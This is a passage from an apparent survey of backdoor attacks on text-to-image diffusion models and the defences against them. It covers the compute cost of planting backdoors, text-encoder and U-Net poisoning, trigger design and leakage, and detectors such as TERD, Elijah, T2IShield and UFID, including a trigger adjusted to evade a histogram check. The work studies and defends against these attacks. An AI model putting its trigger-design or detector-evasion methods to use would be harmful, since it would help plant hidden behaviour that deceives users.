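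Freezing saves less time than memory. The frozen layers still have to run forwards, because the trained block needs their output. The program can skip most of the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes roughly twice as much computing as the forward pass. So freezing alone can cut the time by about two-thirds at most, but the table shows a cut of 81% compared with BadT2I. Part of the difference probably comes from BadT2I's frozen copy, which BadBlocks doesn't use.

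Wu and colleagues give fairer comparisons in the paper's appendix, where they ran older attacks with and without the freezing. With it, the time for a pass fell from about 3.3 hours to 1.5 for BadDiffusion, and from about 3 hours to 1.5 for VillanDiffusion. Freezing alone seems to save around half the time, which is useful but less than the 80% given in the abstract.

The 3.2 hours for the text-encoder attack are hard to believe. Wang and colleagues needed 64 seconds for the entire attack, and Struppek and colleagues less than two minutes. The difference in speed between an A40 and an A800 is too small to explain a 180-fold gap. Wu and colleagues may have passed pictures through the denoising network during training, which the original attack never does. Their combination of the two attacks trains blocks of that network, which is some evidence that they did.

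BadBlocks takes little computing only in comparison with attacks that retrain the image-generating part of the model. Wu and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, which would take seven hours at the speed in the table. They did not include EvilEdit in their comparison.

### Training on fewer denoising steps

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, report larger savings, with an attack that runs up to 15.07 times as fast and uses 82% less memory. They found two kinds of waste. First, the changes that a backdoor makes during training are concentrated in certain parts of the network, so an attacker can leave the other parts unchanged. Second, only some of the denoising steps matter much for planting a backdoor, but ordinary training picks a step at random for each example, so much of its time goes to steps that contribute little.

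These two savings multiply. If only one step in five mattered, for example, an attacker who trained on those steps alone would need a fifth of the examples. If freezing most of the network then made each example three times as cheap, the whole attack would be 15 times as fast. (The numbers are only an illustration, not a breakdown of the result.)

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) supports the idea that some denoising steps matter more than others. It limited the trigger and the backdoor's response to one part of the denoising process, in tests on small photos and pictures of traffic signs. Backdoors placed at the beginning or in the middle worked much better than those near the end. This makes sense because a picture's content takes shape while it is still mostly noise, and the last steps only fill in detail.

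The speedup of "up to" 15.07 times is a best case, and the resulting time depends on the attack used for comparison. Applied to the twelve hours for BadT2I, it would cut the time to about 49 minutes. This would be a big improvement for an attacker who has to train the image part, but still far slower than the 64 seconds for the text encoder.

### Where a backdoor sits in the network

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 is a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy array through a series of blocks and then enlarges it through a series of upsampling blocks. Wu and colleagues found that the last upsampling block matters most for planting a backdoor. By training only this small part of the network, they got success rates above 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, version 2.1 and Realistic Vision 4.0, a model derived from Stable Diffusion.

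The attack also reduced the quality of ordinary pictures less. On version 1.5, the FID rose by about 4%, from 17.98 to 18.78, compared with 73% for an attack that trained the whole U-Net at the same poison rate. Training more of the upsampling blocks didn't make the backdoor more reliable, and training too many made it worse.

Other experiments suggest that backdoors aren't confined to the last block. The text-encoder attack leaves the entire U-Net unchanged. EvilEdit changes all the cross-attention layers, and REDEditing worked badly when Guo and colleagues edited only the first or the last of them.

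The type of target probably explains much of the difference. Wu and colleagues judged success by how closely the output resembled one particular picture. The last block can reproduce that picture alone, since it receives the trigger through its own attention layers and only has to push the output towards the same pixels every time. An object swap requires a different change in every picture, and earlier blocks determine most of that change. Nobody has shown that training only the last block would be enough for such a swap.

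Even for a fixed picture, the small block had trouble reproducing detailed targets when fewer than 10% of the examples carried the backdoor. An attacker who uses it to save computing may therefore need more poisoned data.

It is less clear which layers inside the block the backdoor needs. Wu and colleagues found that no single type of layer was enough. In the text, they write that the attention and normalisation layers together can hold the backdoor, while the remaining layers, the ResNet layers, mainly protect the quality of ordinary pictures. But in the caption of the figure with these results, they write that an effective attack needs the ResNet and attention layers.

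A backdoor can thus sit in several different places, and the attacker can choose the cheapest one that suits his target.

### Do these figures hold for newer models?

Most of these measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1, which all date from 2022. Researchers still rely on them. For example, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, published in September 2026, compares five attacks on version 1.5, including BadT2I, EvilEdit and the one from *STEDiff*. Newer generators are much larger, and many process text differently.

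Guo and colleagues tried REDEditing on SDXL, which still has cross-attention layers. The success rate was 84.6%, down from about 91% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and the FID was 92.07, compared with about 26 on the older versions. The higher FID may not mean that the attack severely damaged ordinary pictures, because Guo and colleagues don't give the FID of an unaltered SDXL. SDXL also did slightly better than the older versions on another measure, which compares pictures from the clean and altered models directly. Guo and colleagues suggest that SDXL's developers filtered unsafe pictures more strictly, but that would hardly explain worse pictures of ordinary subjects such as zebras.

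Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are harder to attack by model editing. In older models, the text encoder computes a prompt's vectors once, and every cross-attention layer receives the same ones. The attacker therefore knows each matrix's input in advance and can solve the equation for it. The newer models put text and image vectors through attention together, and each layer updates both. By the second layer, the vector for "cat" depends on the half-finished picture as well as the prompt, so the equation no longer has one fixed input. Wang and colleagues write that EvilEdit works on any text-to-image diffusion model because it edits the cross-attention layers, but this can't be true for models without separate cross-attention layers.

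The text encoder is still open to attack. In *TWIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made FLUX draw a cat instead of a dog by altering only one of its two text encoders, according to *Tuning Just Enough*.

*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) contains the most thorough test on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3. This model has three text encoders with a total of 5,584 million weights, 45 times as many as the single encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two of them are from the CLIP family. The third, T5-XXL, comes from a language model and is by far the largest. At 16 bytes per weight, training all of T5-XXL would take about 76 GB of memory, not counting intermediate results, which is too much for a gaming card.

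The researchers got around this with low-rank adapters, a common method for cheap fine-tuning. They froze each weight matrix $W$ and added the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a 4,096 by 4 $B$ and a 4 by 4,096 $A$ contain 32,768 in total, or 0.2% as many. The rest of the attack follows the text-encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues, applied to each encoder separately.

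The researchers also tested which of the three encoders an attacker has to alter. The table shows the smallest set that worked as well as all three.

| What the trigger changes | Encoders altered | Success, all three trained in full | Success, adapters | Weights trained with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| One object | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
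| The style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| An action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

Having several encoders protects the model only a little. The clean encoders make it harder to replace a whole scene, and altering only the two CLIP encoders gave a success rate of 70%. But altering a single encoder was enough to replace a dog with something else. Ordinary pictures hardly changed, with FIDs between 24.3 and 25.0 for the adapters and 24.5 for the clean model. The tests of whole scenes and styles used only 50 captions, so differences of a point or two in their success rates are too small to be meaningful.

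Training 0.2% of the weights takes more than 0.2% of the time needed to train them all, because each caption still has to pass through the whole encoder. But the attack never runs the image part, so it doesn't need more computing when developers make that part larger.

Attacks that train the image part need more memory as that part grows. Training all 12 billion weights of FLUX.1 would take about 192 GB at 16 bytes each, more than two 80 GB cards can hold. With adapters, the attacker can store the frozen weights at a lower precision of two bytes each, which takes about 24 GB, plus memory for intermediate results. Dai and colleagues have planted a backdoor in FLUX.1 by fine-tuning, so its size doesn't rule the attack out.

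## Why are triggers and responses so often fixed?

Guo and colleagues call the third limit "rigid trigger responses", a phrase that combines two things an attacker chooses separately. The trigger is what the input has to contain, and the response is what the model then does. If a look-alike letter always produces Rick Astley, both are fixed. But the same letter can instead turn any scene black and white, and then the picture differs with every prompt.

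### Who puts the trigger into the input

A trigger does nothing until it reaches the model, and the route depends on what kind of trigger it is.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Who can put it into the input |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the starting noise | A grey box | Whoever runs the sampler |
| Invisible or look-alike character | A zero-width space, a Cyrillic "o" | A prompt-writing tool, or a user who copies a prepared prompt |
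| Rare token | "cf", "[V]" | The attacker |
| Common word or phrase | "beautiful cat" | Any user, unknowingly |
| Sentence structure | A rare order of nouns and verbs | A tool that rewrites prompts, or a user by chance |
| Meaning | A certain subject doing a certain thing in a certain place | Any user who asks for that scene |

Noise triggers are the hardest to deliver. In the scenario that Chou and colleagues describe for BadDiffusion, the victim downloads the model and runs it with his own software, which draws the starting noise. An attacker who publishes the model can't add the trigger to that noise unless he also supplies the software or runs the model as a service. The trigger also practically never appears by chance, because random noise would have to shift a whole square of pixels as far as the trigger does. The exception is the repair of damaged photos, where whoever uploads the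 photo can include the trigger.

Characters spread more easily. Struppek and colleagues suggest distributing them through malicious prompt tools or in poisoned prompts posted online. Anyone who copies such a prompt also copies the hidden character. Some characters are easier to spot, however. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, includes the example "a phôto of a dog", where a careful reader would notice the accent.

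Rare tokens are even more conspicuous. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) rejects "cf" because people and programs can easily spot it, and prefers look-alike letters or everyday phrases such as "teddy bear". But a rare token makes sense if the attacker plans to type it himself. Zhai and colleagues give the example of someone who adds the trigger to a harmless-looking prompt to get pornography from a service that filters prompts. They also mention a benign use, in which a model's owner plants a backdoor as a watermark and, if a copy turns up elsewhere, types the trigger to show where it came from.

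An attacker who wants to reach unsuspecting users without altering their prompts needs a trigger made of words they already use. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) makes this argument for natural-language triggers. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the trigger is "stop sign" and the model draws a speed limit sign. Someone generating pictures to train a traffic-sign recogniser would type that phrase many times and might never look at the results.

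A trigger can be a sentence structure rather than a particular word. In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (also titled *Trigger without Trace*), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) picked structures that rarely occur in a collection of real users' prompts. One was determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun, as in "The cat on the roof waits for dinner". The rarity prevents accidental triggering, but it also means that few victims will write such a sentence unprompted.

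### Every time, and only then

An attacker wants the backdoor to fire whenever the trigger is present and never otherwise. Missed triggers hurt the attack, but false activations can hurt it more, because inputs that merely resemble the trigger may be far more common than the trigger itself. Suppose a backdoor is meant to produce a zebra when someone types "beautiful cat", and people type "cat" a hundred times as often. If the backdoor also fires on 1% of the "cat" prompts, it will produce as many unwanted zebras as wanted ones, and the unwanted ones lead people to complain about the model.

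An unusual character almost removes this problem, because it gives the text encoder the same token every time and ordinary prompts don't contain it, so there are hardly any near misses. The trigger can still fail. One Cyrillic "o" was usually enough to produce an image of Rick Astley, but for some prompts Struppek and colleagues had to change more than one letter to remove all traces of the original scene.

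Many prompts can contain part of a trigger phrase made of ordinary words, and Zhai and colleagues found that fragments of "I love diffusion" also produced their patch. The text encoder splits the phrase into four tokens: "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". In plain poisoning, these four always appear together and with the patch. Nothing in the data trains the model to respond only when all four are present, so it can lower its loss by responding to any one, which is probably why fragments were enough.

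Four tokens can form 14 incomplete combinations, even ignoring their order. To teach the model to ignore these, Zhai and colleagues put random fragments into half of the captions that preserve normal behaviour, and misplaced copies of the whole phrase into the other half. This training made the trigger more rigid, since a user who writes "I love diffusion" in the middle of a sentence now gets a normal picture. They show both the unwanted activation and the fix through example pictures, without success rates.

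Wang and colleagues met the same problem in EvilEdit. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a gun as the target, either word could set off the backdoor alone, until they added a term for each word to the equation:

$$\lVert W'c_{\text{trigger}} - Wc_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert W'p_i - Wp_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W' - W\rVert^2$$

Here the $p_i$ are the vectors for "beautiful" and "cat", and the middle term penalises any change in their keys and values.

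An invented example shows roughly how much protecting a word can weaken the trigger. Suppose "beautiful cat" and "cat" are single vectors, each with a squared length of 9, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 1. Without protection, the phrase receives 90% of the shift towards the gun, and "cat" alone receives 72%. If the attacker protects "cat", its share drops to 15%, but the phrase's share also drops, to 79%. The more alike the two vectors are, the more this protection weakens the trigger. In Wang and colleagues' example pictures, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a beautiful flower" gave normal results after they had protected both "beautiful" and "cat".

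The personalisation attacks of Huang and colleagues illustrate both sides of this problem. With "beautiful car" as the trigger, DreamBooth made "beautiful" and "car" unreliable on their own, whereas Textual Inversion left both words intact. Textual Inversion gives the phrase its own vocabulary entry, which is about as precise as a trigger can be but presumably also brittle, since "beautiful red car" doesn't contain the entry.

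A made-up token can also affect prompts it wasn't meant to. Huang and colleagues taught a model that "[V]" meant a particular drinks can. "[V] can" also produced that can, but "[V] car" produced cars with a similar texture. A user who saw one of those cars might well wonder what "[V]" was.

### How much a two-word trigger leaks

*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) has the best measurements of partial triggers. The triggers are pairs of everyday words that can appear anywhere in the prompt. When a prompt contains both "doctor" and "reading", for example, the backdoored model tends to draw a dark-skinned doctor. The researchers fine-tuned models on 400 poisoned pictures and on clean pictures for prompts that contained only one of the two words.

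They then wrote 300 varied prompts for each test and generated 20 pictures from each prompt. The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the target. The figures for one word are averages over the two words.

| Trigger words | Target | One word, clean model | One word, backdoored | Both words, clean model | Both words, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | 19.9 | 21.7 | 13.5 | 50.2 |
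| "Einstein", "writing" | Top hat | 6.6 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 47.4 |
| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | 4.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 64.6 |
| "Chinese", "eating" | Old person | 27.6 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 68.8 |
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | 13.2 | 32.6 | 18.2 | 80.8 |
| "professor", "cinematic" | Female professor | 15.3 | 48.8 | 8.6 | 68.5 |

The backdoor leaked in every case, but the amount varied widely. One word added less than 2 points for the yellow wall and more than 33 for the female professor, even though the training included clean pictures for single words. The three targets that involve an object or the background leaked least, and the three that concern only a person's age, skin colour or sex leaked most. This may be because any picture of a professor already shows a person of some sex, so a small influence can change which one, whereas a top hat has to be added to the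 picture. This explanation is only a guess, since it rests on six cases spread over two versions of Stable Diffusion.

Near misses are also a problem for triggers without fixed words. Zhang and colleagues made near misses by swapping, adding and deleting words in the triggered sentences, and trained the encoder to treat them as ordinary prompts. When a trigger is defined by meaning, the attacker also needs varied examples of the trigger itself. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes writing the same scene in several ways, using the active and passive voice and different words, so that every version counts as the trigger. An attacker who uses a fixed character as the trigger avoids most of this work.

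### Why a fixed response is convenient

The response can be an exact picture, an object, a style, or a looser tendency, such as drawing certain people more often. An exact picture is the easiest to train because every poisoned example has the same target, and in BadT2I, models did learn patches more quickly and reliably than object swaps or styles.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of conflicting examples by teaching models the phrase "[V] car" from six pictures. Between one and six of the pictures showed the target dog, and the rest showed ordinary cars. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that a classifier judged closer to a dog than to a car.

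| Dog pictures among the six | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 75 | 0 |
| 4 | 73 | 3 |
| 5 | 98 | 15 |
| 6 | 100 | 77 |

The proportion of dogs in the output didn't match the proportion in the training pictures. With Textual Inversion, two dog pictures out of six produced almost no dogs, while three produced mostly dogs. DreamBooth needed nearly all the pictures to show the same subject, probably because it also had to override the model's existing associations with the word "car". At least with these methods, an attacker can't make a response appear only some of the time just by mixing the pictures in the same proportion.

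A fixed picture is also the easiest to score, because measuring the pixel error takes no judgement. Checking for an object or a style requires a classifier, which makes mistakes.

A bias is even harder to measure. Naseh and colleagues used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to look for the target bias in each picture, and compared its answers with people's on 500 pictures. Both found a top hat in 73.4% of the pictures, but they disagreed on nearly one in ten, so their errors cancelled out in the total. For the doctor's skin colour, they agreed on 97.6% of the pictures.

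Even with a perfect judge, the percentage alone would not measure the attack's effect, because a clean model also produces some of the targets. For prompts with "Chinese" and "eating", the clean model drew an old person in 43.9% of the pictures and the backdoored model did so in 68.8%, about 1.6 times as often. The paper's abstract gives a range of four to eight times, which fits the other five cases but not this one. Researchers who want one clear number for a results table therefore have a reason to choose a target such as a zebra, which a clean model would rarely draw unless asked.

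### What it costs in plausibility

Swapping one object for another can produce a scene that makes no sense, such as EvilEdit's zebra in a scene composed for a cat. Guo and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack, because an unrealistic picture does less harm than a realistic one and is more likely to fail an automatic check of image quality.

The researchers' evidence that REDEditing does better consists mainly of example pictures. On the CLIP score for prompts that openly ask for the zebra, REDEditing gets 29.62 and EvilEdit 23.02, while the researchers' figure for an ideal backdoor is 42.96. This score depends on how clearly the zebra appears as well as on whether the scene suits it, so it doesn't measure plausibility alone. Nobody seems to have asked people which of these pictures they would find suspicious.

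How implausible a swap looks also depends on which objects are swapped. A speed limit sign can stand almost anywhere a stop sign can, so even a crude edit will usually produce a believable street scene. A zebra in a living room looks odd however well the model draws it. Guo and colleagues chose a hard case, so their results probably overstate the problem for an attacker who chooses a target carefully.

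Who sees the image also matters. Someone who typed a secret trigger to get past a filter won't mind an awkward background. But if the victim is an ordinary user, a response that ignores their prompt exposes the attack the first time it appears. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* advises against mapping many different prompts to one output for this reason. Several automatic detectors also look for this kind of regularity.

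### Responses that follow the prompt

BadT2I shows that a response can be flexible even when its trigger is fixed, in this case as one exact character. Its dog-to-cat backdoor drew a kitten for "puppy", a word it had not been trained on. Zhai and colleagues show this in an example picture and don't report how often it happened, so it is unclear how reliably the response generalises.

The bias attack by Naseh and colleagues goes further, changing only details the user didn't specify. If he asks for a president writing a speech, he still gets one, in a new pose and setting each time, but the president is often bald and wears a red tie. The pictures matched their prompts almost as well as a clean model's did (a CLIP score of 19.7 against 19.8). A user who checks a picture against his prompt will find nothing wrong, and can discover the bias only by looking at many pictures together.

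Naseh and colleagues write that the attacker should keep the target from appearing in anywhere near 100% of pictures, because users would notice a president who is always bald. It's less clear that they controlled this rate in their experiments. The target appeared in 100% of 1,000 pictures for the single prompt "a doctor reading a book", but in 80.8% for the varied prompts. For Einstein's top hat, the rate fell from 74.3% on the simple prompt to 47.4% on the varied ones. The lower rates therefore seem more likely to result from harder prompts than from deliberate restraint, and a user who repeated one of the simple prompts would soon see the pattern.

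## How does a fixed trigger give a backdoor away?

A defender can look for a trigger that is the same every time. Input-level detectors check each prompt or noise input while the model runs, and other methods inspect the model before anyone uses it. Detection works much better for triggers in the starting noise than for text triggers, because the defender can look for the noise trigger itself. Detectors for text triggers mostly look for side effects, which depend on the model's response as well as the trigger.

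### A shift in the starting noise

Ordinary starting noise follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Blending a picture of Hello Kitty into the noise changes how often each value occurs. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, built a simple check on this. Their program sorts the numbers in a noise input into 50 bins and compares the result with clean noise using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

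$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the input's numbers in bin $i$, and $q_i$ is the share for clean noise. The score is zero when the two histograms match, but clean noise rarely scores zero because any two random samples differ a little. Sui and colleagues therefore set the threshold at the average score of clean noise plus three standard deviations.

| Starting noise | Score on CIFAR-10 | Score on CelebA |
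|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| *Threshold* | *0.067* | *0.016* |
| Hello Kitty (TrojDiff) | 0.183 | 0.165 |
| Glasses (BadDiffusion) | 0.269 | 0.260 |
| Trigger designed to escape the check | 0.025 | 0.007 |

The check caught every input containing Hello Kitty or the glasses, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean inputs. It takes almost no computation and doesn't need the model's weights.

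Sui and colleagues then defeated their own check by adjusting a trigger until its histogram matched that of clean noise. On CIFAR-10, 99.9% of inputs with this trigger passed the check, about the same share as for clean noise. The backdoor still produced Mickey Mouse 99.9% of the time when he was the target. When the target was horses, it produced them 82.0% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the Hello Kitty trigger.

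This is possible because a histogram records how often each value occurs but not where. The attack mixes 60% noise with 40% trigger, and the mixture has too little spread when the trigger is an ordinary picture. A trigger whose values have a standard deviation of 2 corrects this, since 0.6² + (0.4 × 2)² = 1. This fits Sui and colleagues' observation that the trigger's values grew larger during the adjustment while their average stayed near zero.

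However, the trigger is the same pattern every time, so a defender could probably still find it by comparing inputs with each other. By the same arithmetic, the correlation would be about 0.64 between two inputs containing the trigger and near zero between two clean inputs.

A small patch might escape detection by the histogram without any special design. Sui and colleagues left patches out, partly because people can see them more easily, but hardly anyone looks at starting noise. A 3-by-3-pixel white square covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture. By a rough calculation, it would raise the score by about 0.001, much less than the typical variation of 0.012 between the scores of clean noise.

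### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A defender who has the model's weights can try to work out the trigger from them. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, start from the way a backdoored network handles its trigger. For clean noise, the network's predictions average out to zero at the first denoising step. When the noise contains the trigger, a network backdoored by BadDiffusion also predicts a share of the trigger. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that causes this kind of response:

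$$L(\tau) = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right] - \lambda\tau \,\right\rVert$$

Here $T$ is the noisiest step, and An and colleagues set the share $\lambda$ to 0.5. The program starts with a random pattern and adjusts it to lower the loss, without changing the model's weights. TooBad uses a similar search to design a trigger for an attack.

The search also returns a pattern for a clean model, so the program has to test what the pattern does. It adds the pattern to fresh noise and generates 16 pictures. A backdoored model tends to produce 16 near-copies of the target, while a clean one produces varied and often noisy pictures. Elijah measures how much the pictures differ from each other and how noisy they are, and low values suggest a backdoor.

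An and colleagues tested this on 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored by BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. They trained a classifier on models from some attacks and tested it on models from an attack left out of the training. It was right 98.4% of the time when that attack was TrojDiff and 100% of the time for each of the other two.

A defender may have no backdoored models to learn from. For this case, An and colleagues used only clean models and set the threshold so that 5% of them would cause false alarms. When they used the differences between pictures, accuracy fell to 92% for BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10 and was 100% in the other tests. They tested on only about 30 clean models, a fifth of the total, so one mistake would change the measured false-alarm rate by about three percentage points.

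The reconstructed trigger usually differed from the real one but still set off the backdoor, so a defender doesn't have to find the exact pattern. Elijah also detected a backdoor whose trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. An and colleagues tried to evade Elijah, their own method, by training the network to behave normally at the first step, but then the backdoor failed.

In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object to two of Elijah's assumptions. The share $\lambda$ differs between attacks, and for TrojDiff it is zero because the network predicts only the noise. The pictures also don't have to look alike, since the target can be a whole class, such as horses.

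TERD gets around the unknown share by looking at the network's error, which is its prediction minus the actual noise. When the input contains the trigger, a well-trained backdoored network makes the same error whatever the noise, namely some multiple of the trigger. The defender doesn't know the multiple, but it cancels out if he subtracts the errors for two different samples of noise:

$$L(r) = \lVert e(\epsilon_1, r) - e(\epsilon_2, r)\rVert - \lambda\lVert r\rVert$$

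Here $e(\epsilon, r)$ is the error for noise $\epsilon$ with a candidate trigger $r$, and $\lambda$ is now the weight of a term that rewards larger triggers. Without that term, the search could return $r = 0$, because a network also makes similar errors on clean noise.

The noisy inputs should also contain a trace of the target, which the defender doesn't know either. TERD first estimates a rough trigger at the noisiest steps, where the target hardly matters and random noise can stand in for it. It then generates a picture from this trigger, treats the picture as the target, and refines the trigger.

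Once the trigger is reconstructed, a program can easily test an input by calculating whether its noise is more likely to come from a bell curve centred on zero or from one centred on the trigger. For example, if the trigger shifts a square of 14 by 14 pixels by −1, the square's average is about −1 instead of 0. A cut-off at −0.5 is seven standard deviations from either value, so the test would be wrong about once in a trillion inputs. The reconstruction can be fairly poor as long as it is clearly closer to the real trigger than zero is.

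TERD made no mistakes in samples of 50,000 noise inputs. It also made none on 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, which it judged by how far the reconstructed trigger was from zero. Reconstructing the trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on an A100, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model from scratch, and testing an input took under 0.003 seconds.

TERD can also set its threshold from clean models alone, but Mo and colleagues used 100 of them. Training them all from scratch, at about 30 hours each, would take a defender around 3,000 hours. The defender would need to do this only once, since the threshold for CIFAR-10 also worked for models that make larger pictures.

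Elijah's accuracy was nearly 100% in An and colleagues' tests but much lower in Mo and colleagues' tests. In the latter, it found 52% of the models backdoored by BadDiffusion, and in the TrojDiff test it classified every model, clean or not, as backdoored. Mo and colleagues trained the classifiers for both methods on a single combination of trigger and target, whereas An and colleagues used a wider range of examples. Elijah's high accuracy therefore seems to depend on training its classifier on enough other backdoors.

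TERD's weak point is faint triggers. It began to miss backdoors when Mo and colleagues reduced TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength, but the model's ordinary pictures also became much worse. In the example of the square, a trigger that faint would put the cut-off only 0.7 standard deviations from each average, and about a quarter of inputs would fall on the wrong side. The network has to distinguish the same overlapping inputs, so an attacker can't make a fixed noise trigger much harder to detect by weakening it without also causing the network to mix up clean and triggered inputs.

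None of this helps against triggers in the prompt, which leave the starting noise unchanged. Mo and colleagues set such attacks aside because they think cleaning the text encoder or having a person inspect the inputs easily stops them. That is too optimistic, because BadT2I doesn't change the text encoder and a person can't see a zero-width space.

### Attention maps that look alike

In an ordinary picture of a dog under an umbrella, the cross-attention maps for "dog" and "umbrella" have different shapes, because each word acts on a different part of the picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *T2IShield* that a trigger can make the maps for all the words look alike. Their explanation is that a trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own content into the picture.

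They built two tests on this. The quicker one averages each word's map over the 50 denoising steps and measures how far it is from the average map of the whole prompt:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i - \bar M\rVert$$

Here $M_i$ is the map for token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average map and $L$ is the number of tokens. A low value means the maps are alike, and the detector flags any prompt that scores below 2.5. The other test computes a covariance matrix, which describes in more detail how the maps vary together, and passes it to a classifier trained on clean and triggered prompts.

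Wang and colleagues tested only two attacks, VillanDiffusion and the text-encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues, both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 3,000 clean prompts from real users and 3,000 prompts with triggers. The triggers and targets had not appeared in training. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | Test | Triggered prompts detected | False alarms on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
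| Text encoder | Distance from the average map | 98 | 8 |
| Text encoder | Covariance | 86 | 3 |
| VillanDiffusion | Distance from the average map | 96 | 49 |
| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 95 | 23 |

Wang and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that are real, rather than false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the precision, assuming each test had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as the full set did.

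By this calculation, the quicker test flags about half of clean prompts in models backdoored by VillanDiffusion. The threshold is the same for both attacks, so clean prompts probably produce more similar maps in these models. The extra training on pictures of faces may have caused this.

The detector also works less well against an attack it wasn't trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained the covariance classifier only on VillanDiffusion, it caught 68% of the text-encoder triggers. When they trained it only on the text-encoder triggers, it caught 84% of VillanDiffusion's.

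Both tests take less than 0.04 seconds on a gaming card that needs 14 seconds to generate a picture, but they can't run until the picture is finished. To find the trigger in a flagged prompt and rule out false alarms, T2IShield splits the prompt in half and generates a picture from one half. If the picture still resembles the original, the trigger is probably in that half, and the program splits it again. If neither half reproduces the picture, the alarm was false. This takes another 39 seconds per flagged prompt.

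### Pictures that stay the same

A customer who uses an image generator through a website can't see its attention maps. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that needs only prompts and pictures. It adds a different unrelated phrase, such as "Iron Man", to each of four copies of the prompt, then compares the resulting pictures with each other and with the original picture. The added phrases should change the picture a lot if the prompt is ordinary, but if it contains a trigger that forces the model to draw a cat, all the pictures will show a cat.

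UFID encodes the pictures with CLIP and averages the similarity over all pairs. It sets its threshold using 20 clean prompts. Guan and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 models trained on captioned faces and on Pokémon. The ranges in the table cover both datasets, and the false-alarm rates again assume equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. The last column gives the AUC, the chance that a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

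| Attack | What the trigger produces | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | One exact picture | 93–95 | 8–9 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Text encoder | One fixed scene | 84–85 | 13–17 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Text encoder | The prompt's scene in black and white | 81 | 18–20 | 0.87 |
| Personalisation | One particular object | 72–77 | 23–28 | 0.81–0.82 |

UFID performs worse as the response varies more with the prompt. The two text-encoder attacks are the best comparison because both use a Cyrillic "o" as the trigger and differ only in the response. UFID therefore detects a backdoor mainly by its fixed response.

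BadT2I's object backdoor has a fixed trigger, but its output changes with the prompt. Guan and colleagues found that UFID could hardly distinguish prompts containing the trigger from clean ones.

They then added a second check, which uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches the prompt. With it, the AUC was 0.90 for BadT2I's pixel backdoor, 0.94 for its object backdoor and 0.86 for its style backdoor. This test used only 100 prompts per backdoor, all written by ChatGPT. Real users write stranger prompts, and image generators often get those wrong even without a backdoor, so the check would probably cause more false alarms in practice.

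UFID also works on triggers in the starting noise, where it adds a little extra noise instead of a phrase. It caught between 89% and 95% of inputs triggered by TrojDiff or BadDiffusion, with an AUC of at least 0.96. TERD caught all of them in the same comparison, but it needs access to the model's weights. Guan and colleagues ran these tests with the original sampler, which adds fresh randomness at every step. With a deterministic sampler, such a small change might barely alter a clean picture either, so the test could fail.

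The main drawback is having to generate five pictures instead of one. Guan and colleagues write that this slows Stable Diffusion only slightly, which may be true on a powerful server with enough spare capacity to make the pictures in parallel. A busy service would need up to five times as much computing power.

An attacker who knows about UFID can vary the response on purpose. Guan and colleagues simulated this with TrojDiff by mixing clean pictures with the target. Detection got worse as they added clean pictures, but the model also stopped reproducing the target. But the target was a single picture of Mickey Mouse, so the test doesn't apply to an attack like BadT2I, whose responses vary by design.

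### One word that changes too much

Zhai, who had led the work on BadT2I, later helped develop NaviT2I, a detector meant to catch it. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* introduces NaviT2I and explains that T2IShield and UFID fail on some attacks because both assume that the other words in a prompt hardly matter once the trigger is there.

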